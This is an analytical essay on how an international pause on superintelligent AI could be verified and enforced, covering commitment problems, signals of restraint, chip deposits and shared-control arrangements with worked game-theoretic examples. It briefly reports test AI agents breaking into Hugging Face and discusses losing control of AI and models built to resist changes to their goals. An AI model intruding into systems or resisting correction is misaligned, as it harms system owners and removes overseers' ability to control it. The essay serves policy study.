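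The need for powerful AI could grow, however. Scher and colleagues think that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Allison and Herzog show how this might happen with an index that subtracts the ability to detect a nuclear programme from the ability to hide one. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. Concealment improves smoothly because commercial AI keeps getting better at science, while detection improves in steps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. If concealment gained 8 points a year, it would overtake detection in less than four years. A 20-point improvement in detection before then would delay this by two and a half years. Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

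Inspectors of a mutual pause would have an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack, because a state that cheats has no AI above the limit until its secret project succeeds. Until then, inspectors who use the best permitted AI are at least as well equipped as that state. But as AI becomes cheaper, they may have too many small sites to check. Scher and Thiergart note that verification is much easier when only the most capable systems matter.

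Ordinary software can handle the routine parts of reading inspection data, such as comparing declared work with chip records and flagging mismatches. Judging research is harder, because a reviewer deciding whether a new method would make AI much more capable needs to understand it almost as well as its inventor. An AI reviewer would therefore have to be close to the agreement's capability limit, but it would not have to exceed that limit unless the inventor did too.

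Stopping an illicit project is easier before it is finished than afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could sabotage such a project with relative ease, and cutting off its chips or power requires no advanced AI. Cyber operations are probably the enforcement task that comes closest to needing frontier AI today. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which shows that frontier models can attack computer systems, but enforcers may not need such models to disable a data centre.

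Defenders might need a superintelligence of their own to counter one that has already been built. But the restriction has failed by then, so this is more a reason to prepare for failure than a reason to give the enforcer forbidden AI from the beginning. The first step of the dilemma, that enforcement needs powerful AI, is therefore weak for detection and strong only for an emergency that good detection would help to prevent.

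### Whether the enforcer gains a shortcut

A tool that counts cooling towers in satellite images brings its owner no closer to superintelligence. But a general system that plans cyber operations, reads research and writes code could immediately be used for AI development. How much an enforcement tool helps its owner build superintelligence therefore depends on how general it is. It also depends on how many chips the tool runs on, because an enforcer with a huge exempt data centre has its own compute overhang, meaning chips it could quickly switch to AI development.

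An enforcer that reaches powerful AI first might still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably.

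In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. So the dilemma's third step doesn't require the enforcer to have a real shortcut, as long as rivals believe it has one. Handing enforcement to a private company might not ease these fears either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's achievements to the power of the American state.

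### A worked case

The following example does not come from a published study. It uses Aarne and Petrie's stability condition, with winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a party complies if its chance of winning after defecting is below 0.74. The chances of winning in the example are invented.

| Who holds the enforcement tools | Chance of winning after defecting | Value of defecting | What the party does |
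|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0.80 for each side | 1.08 | Both sides defect |
| **Both sides, jointly** | 0.60 for each side | 0.81 | Both sides comply |
| **One side only: the enforcer** | 0.85 | 1.15 | Defects |
| **One side only: its rival** | 0.45 | 0.61 | Complies, if it trusts the enforcer |

Detection tools don't have to be very good. Suppose a defector wins 90% of the time if nobody notices and 50% of the time if the other side finds out early. If the defector's overall chance of winning is 80%, the other side finds out early in 25% of cases. The agreement holds once that share reaches 40%, so an additional method would only need to catch one in five of the violations that existing methods miss. A narrow tool could plausibly do that, which is another reason to doubt that enforcement needs frontier AI.

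The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because the rival receives the full value of the agreement only if the enforcer also complies. Defecting first is worth 0.61 to the rival. If the enforcer breaks out first, the rival has a 15% chance of winning, worth 0.20. The rival therefore does better by defecting first if it puts the chance of betrayal above about 49%. The enforcer gains by defecting, so a rival that knows the figures should put that chance very high.

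A reserve of chips would improve the rival's chance of winning after a betrayal, and could also deter the enforcer from betraying it. Suppose the reserve raised the rival's chance from 15% to 35%. The enforcer's chance would fall to 65%, and defection would be worth only 0.88 to it, so it would comply. But a secret reserve can't deter an enforcer that doesn't know about it. The parties would do better to permit equal, visible reserves, as long as these did not raise the rival's chance of defecting successfully above 74%.

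### Enforcement by a leading state

Some people would accept the inequality and let the leader enforce the rules. Aschenbrenner, for example, proposes a coalition that is securely ahead and offers others a share of the benefits. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, predicts that the first country or countries to build superintelligence will keep everyone else from building it too, by force if necessary. This is only a prediction, but other governments have reason to fear that outcome.

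A single enforcer is attractive because it can act quickly. It needs no vote, it shares its methods with nobody, and no suspect can block its searches. It may also be the only enforcer available if the other powers can't agree. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly, and says it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

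A more extreme proposal would leave enforcement to whoever builds artificial general intelligence first. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes a plan in which an institution uses such AI to shut down every other AI project in the world by force, and argues against it. Its main objection is that in the years before the act, an institution that openly or secretly prepares to disable its rivals frightens them into racing, hiding their work or attacking. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* applies the same objection to a laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's AI chips.

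A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* replied that persuading all the major governments to act together might be even harder. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes cooperation is possible, but it doesn't remove the fear, and in the worked example fear alone makes the rival defect.

The leading state's promises are hard to believe because it will be stronger when it has to keep them. Patell and Guest divide this commitment problem into two parts. A "power shift" changes what the state can gain by breaking its word, so a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A "type shift" changes what the state wants, because new leaders take office or power changes the existing ones.

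Changes of government alone could undermine an enforcer. If each new government had a 15% chance of being willing to exploit its position, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the next five would be willing. In the worked example, a 49% chance is enough for the rival to defect.

The weaker side also has to bargain early. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader keeps its lead but promises not to use it to threaten others, from a balance-of-power guarantee, which limits the lead itself. They expect leaders to offer the sovereignty guarantee. Laggards may insist on a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage, because a promise not to threaten them will be hard to enforce once the leader is far ahead.

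### Four ways to signal restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not destroy their independence, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They assume only that other governments might fear such power enough to start a preventive war, not that AI will provide it. Any state that holds the strongest enforcement tools faces the same question.

In this model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The United States first sends a costly signal. The rival then decides whether to fight a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it, which only an aggressive government would want to do. Suppose exploiting the advantage would raise an aggressive government's payoff by 10 and a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 3.

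| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | When the rival can believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | If breaking the promise costs at least 10 |
| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops to show resolve | Almost never |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Almost never |
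| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it recovers the cost by showing restraint | A deposit that a third party holds | If the deposit is worth at least 10 and the United States can't seize it |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government gains more from being trusted. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 13, since it would avoid the war and also exploit its advantage later. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to send any signal that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

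Tying hands works differently, because a large enough penalty removes the temptation. Both kinds of government then make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe without learning which kind it faces. The rival learns this only in a special case, where an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use. With these figures, the penalty would have to be at least 13, and the aggressive government would have to expect to lose at least 3 by leaving its advantage unused.

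Ordinary politics probably can't impose penalties that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries usually punish bad conduct in later dealings, but they might have little influence over a country that had become dominant. Breaking a promise would still do some damage to a country's reputation, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which the prospect of such damage made assurances more credible.

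The problem is easier when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival would lose 20 if defeated, so it prefers war only if it sees more than a 15% chance of being overrun. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24% chance of being overrun, so the rival attacks. If signals of restraint lower the last estimate to 40%, the chance of being overrun falls to 12% and the rival waits. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the signals would have to lower the last estimate below 15%.

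Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, each weak by itself. The United States could appoint officials with records of restraint, give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are about to appear.

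The last measure would be particularly difficult for an enforcer, because a model that refuses to violate another country's sovereignty would also refuse to sabotage a forbidden data centre there. The enforcer would need an exception for illicit AI projects, but the rival's fear is that the enforcer will decide for itself which projects are illicit.

### Deposits and automatic limits

If promises are too weak, the enforcer could place something valuable outside its control as a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest storing many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, so the deposit could last indefinitely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A deposit with a fixed return date would be less useful, because an aggressive government could wait until then to break its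 word.

It is hard to decide how large a deposit should be. The enforcer in the worked case gains 0.15 by defecting, so a slightly larger deposit would deter it if it were certain to lose that deposit. If it could take the deposit back whenever it won the race, it would lose the deposit only 23.5% of the time, and the deposit would have to be worth about 0.63. If progress in AI meanwhile doubled the prize to 3, even a deposit it was certain to lose would have to be worth 1.30, more than the whole agreement is worth to it. The host country would also gain leverage over American computing that it could use in unrelated disputes.

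Other mechanisms would limit the weapons themselves. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner might try to fake an attack to set it off, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. For an enforcer, the equivalent would be a tool that works only against sites the parties have already listed. Such a tool would be hard to use for a general attack but useless against a site nobody had found.

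Automatic degradation would shut down some of the enforcer's own assets if evidence showed that it had struck first. The Iran nuclear deal had a related rule that United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on leaders being willing to impose it, but a false alarm could disable a country's data centres, and a rival might try to trigger a false alarm deliberately. Patell and Guest accept that all these mechanisms need major technical work and that Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

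The most complete guarantee would be to build only AI that couldn't be used for conquest or would refuse to take part in it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check every known model and rule out unknown ones. The guarantee would also have to cover each successor the AI helped design. If developers achieved this by making the AI resist changes to its goals, they would give up a safeguard against losing control of it.

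### Who should hold the tools

The remaining option is to change who controls enforcement. Each arrangement below reduces the enforcer's temptation, and each creates new problems.

| Arrangement | New veto | New leak | New abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint control of enforcement systems** | A suspect can block a search of itself | Each side learns how the other might be caught | The controllers spare each other and police everyone else |
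| **Shared signing power over chip rules** | Any signatory can block an urgent change | Signatories learn of security flaws before others fix them | A state withholds its signature to win unrelated concessions |
| **Tools limited to one task** | Little, if each side runs its own | Tests of the limits show cheats what the tool misses | The owner secretly retrains the tool for other work |
| **Equal access to the same AI** | A supplier may delay access to newer versions | One broken security device can release the model | Each side uses the AI to spy on the other |
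| **Expiring mandates** | Anyone whose vote is necessary can end enforcement | Cheats know when searches may stop | The enforcer breaks out before the end date or invents an emergency |

Aarne and Petrie's ideas for chips include devices with two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock if the processors' outputs differ. The two sides could jointly control an enforcement system in the same way, by running it on paired machines and requiring both sides to approve each search. The system could still work if suspects vetoed some searches. In the worked case, the tools lower a defector's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.60 when they run, so they would have to run in only about 30% of cases to bring it below 0.74. However, a guilty party would veto exactly the searches that matter. Denying the suspect a vote solves this among three or more parties, but between two it leaves the accuser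 in sole control.

Shared signing power suits stable rules better than urgent enforcement. If every major bloc has to sign each change, the bloc most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules are. More signatories protect better against abuse but slow decisions further. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one signature, which would give them a stake without giving each a veto. Aarne and Petrie would also always let chips run in small clusters and do some work already approved as safe, so that no coalition could use the rules to shut down all of a country's computing.

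Enforcement tools limited to one task ease the dilemma because they would do little to help the enforcer break out of the agreement. In the worked case, the tools cut a defector's chance of winning to 0.60, and misusing them could raise that chance by up to 14 percentage points before the agreement failed. Misuse of a satellite-image classifier would add much less than that, while misuse of a general-purpose AI research system might add more. It is harder to prove that a general model with some abilities removed will stay limited, because anyone who has its weights can often retrain it cheaply.

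In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think states can't control AI as such, because its civilian and military forms are often identical. They propose a related approach, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable through distinct hardware, watermarks or safety rules. Enforcement systems could be marked the same way, so that inspectors would notice if one were doing other work. But the cartel might also protect its members' advantages.

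Equal access removes the gap between the two main powers. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to run a model on another state's secure chips so that the state can use it privately and keep using it, but can't copy its weights. If the model is above the limit, however, both powers then have the kind of AI the pause was supposed to prevent. Sharing it makes each power safer from the other, but it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, and it doubles the number of places the model could be stolen from. Equal access to permitted models has none of these drawbacks and may be enough to detect violations.

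Expiring mandates deal with type shift better than with power shift. A new government has to renew its commitment openly, and the other parties can inspect the tools before they agree. But an enforcer that has already become dominant can ignore the expiry date, so each mandate has to be much shorter than the time an enforcer would need to turn the tools into a decisive lead. For chip rules, Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example and let a majority extend the current version if the parties can't agree on a new one. Applying the same provision to enforcement would stop one state from ending all searches, but it would also let a majority keep an abusive system running.

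Letting each side own narrow detection tools, and requiring joint approval for anything more powerful, would probably create the fewest new dangers. But this would not cover an emergency in which someone has already built a forbidden system. For that case, the parties could prepare a sealed reserve of chips and models that two of three blocs would have to open together. The reserve would have to be powerful enough to help against a superintelligence, which would make it the most valuable target for anyone planning to break out of the agreement.
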